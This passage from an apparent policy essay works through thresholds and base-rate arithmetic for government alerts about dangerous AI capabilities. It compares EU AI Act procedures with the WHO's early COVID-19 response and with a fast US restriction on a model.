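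The margin for error has to cover both delay and measurement error. If testing a model and arranging the meeting take three months, then at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months the cyber horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(3/4.7), or 1.56, in the meantime. So the alarm should go off at 8/1.56, or about 5.1 hours. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of two, the alarm has to go off at about 2.6 hours. If the measurement then turns out to be right, governments will meet 4.7 months earlier than necessary.

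They would also have to agree whether the best estimate or one end of the confidence interval should trigger an alert. With an eight-hour threshold, METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks (12 hours) would have triggered one, but the lower bound (5 hours) would not.

A workable rule would name one official to receive each alert, give that person a few days to call a meeting of the member states, and list the decisions the meeting must make. Addressing the alert to "member states" is too vague, because each can assume that another will call the meeting.

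### Why most alarms would be false

Like a monitor that watches a million agent sessions for ten dangerous ones, even a good test for a rare ability gives mostly false alarms. Suppose testers examine 1,000 model versions, of which ten have a dangerous ability. The test detects 90 per cent of the dangerous versions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It catches nine of the ten, but it also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless versions. Only nine alarms in 59, or 15 per cent, are real. In general,

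share of alarms that are real = *s* *r* / (*s* *r* + *f* (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the share of versions that are dangerous, *s* is the share of those that the test detects, and *f* is the share of harmless versions that it wrongly flags.

A second, equally accurate test changes this, but how much depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Dangerous versions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
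|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Two independent tests are both positive | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Both are positive, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 8.1 | 25 | 25% |
| Either of two independent tests is positive | 9.9 | 97 | 9% |

If the tests are independent, requiring two positive results removes nearly all the false alarms. But if the second team uses the developer's questions and software, it will probably repeat many of the same errors, and three-quarters of the alarms will still be false. A second test is therefore much more useful when the second team designs it.

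The second test also misses one in ten of the dangerous versions that the first caught. For a grave enough danger, such as help with a biological weapon, officials might accept 97 false alarms to catch almost every dangerous version, as long as each alarm leads only to further tests.

The right rule for an alert depends on the response it triggers. Under the losses assumed earlier for acting on a provisional finding, holding a release for two weeks was worthwhile if the finding had at least a 20 to 33 per cent chance of being true. A single positive test gives only a 15 per cent chance. Two independent positive tests give 77 per cent, which is well above that range but still below the 83 per cent needed to justify the law that would take years to repeal.

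The EU's procedure fits this arithmetic fairly well. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and many alerts that meet it may turn out to be wrong. But an alert leads first to questions or an evaluation, which serves as the second test. The Commission cannot require a provider to reduce a systemic risk without an evaluation. The panel can therefore accept being wrong fairly often. If its members wait until they are nearly certain, they will lose most of the advantage of an alert.

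### Whether warnings change decisions

Evidence on these alerts comes mostly from individual cases, and the best-documented one is discouraging. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but was divided, and the director-general declared an international emergency on 30 January. This was the highest alert the rules then allowed, yet many governments did little until March. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed what went wrong, called February 2020 "a lost month".

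The US government moved much faster on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, restricting access three days after the release. Officials had found a legal power they could use at once, and only one company had to comply. Governments responding to COVID-19, by contrast, had to close schools and borders at enormous cost. This suggests that a warning changes a decision most easily when an official already has the power to act and the action is simple to reverse. It doesn't show that warnings about AI work better than warnings about pandemics.

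The EU has the powers to respond but has used them slowly. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The companies' replies to its November questions arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (KultureGeek). The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, 143 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

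Part of that delay has legal and diplomatic causes unrelated to the speed of reporting. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing at all. The Commission also has to consider that the investigations could worsen relations with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies (Bloomberg). A two-week deadline for answering alerts would not solve either problem, but it would force the AI Office to take a position sooner.

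Most governments also lack the technical staff to judge a warning. The Commission has brought in 60 experts to help, but they have other jobs and did not meet in person until 23 November. The panel is still working out the scope of its first projects on cyber risk, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. More frequent alerts would give the same people more work, and if the alerts were as accurate as in the single test above, most of that work would go on false alarms.

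Official calendars delay the response further. The AI Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March, so member states may not discuss a December alert at a regular meeting for about three months. In the United States, the shutdown bill that two members of Congress introduced in July will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

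Legislatures can avoid some of this by giving officials powers before they need them, as the EU did with the AI Act. Doing so also takes time. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began more than five years later.
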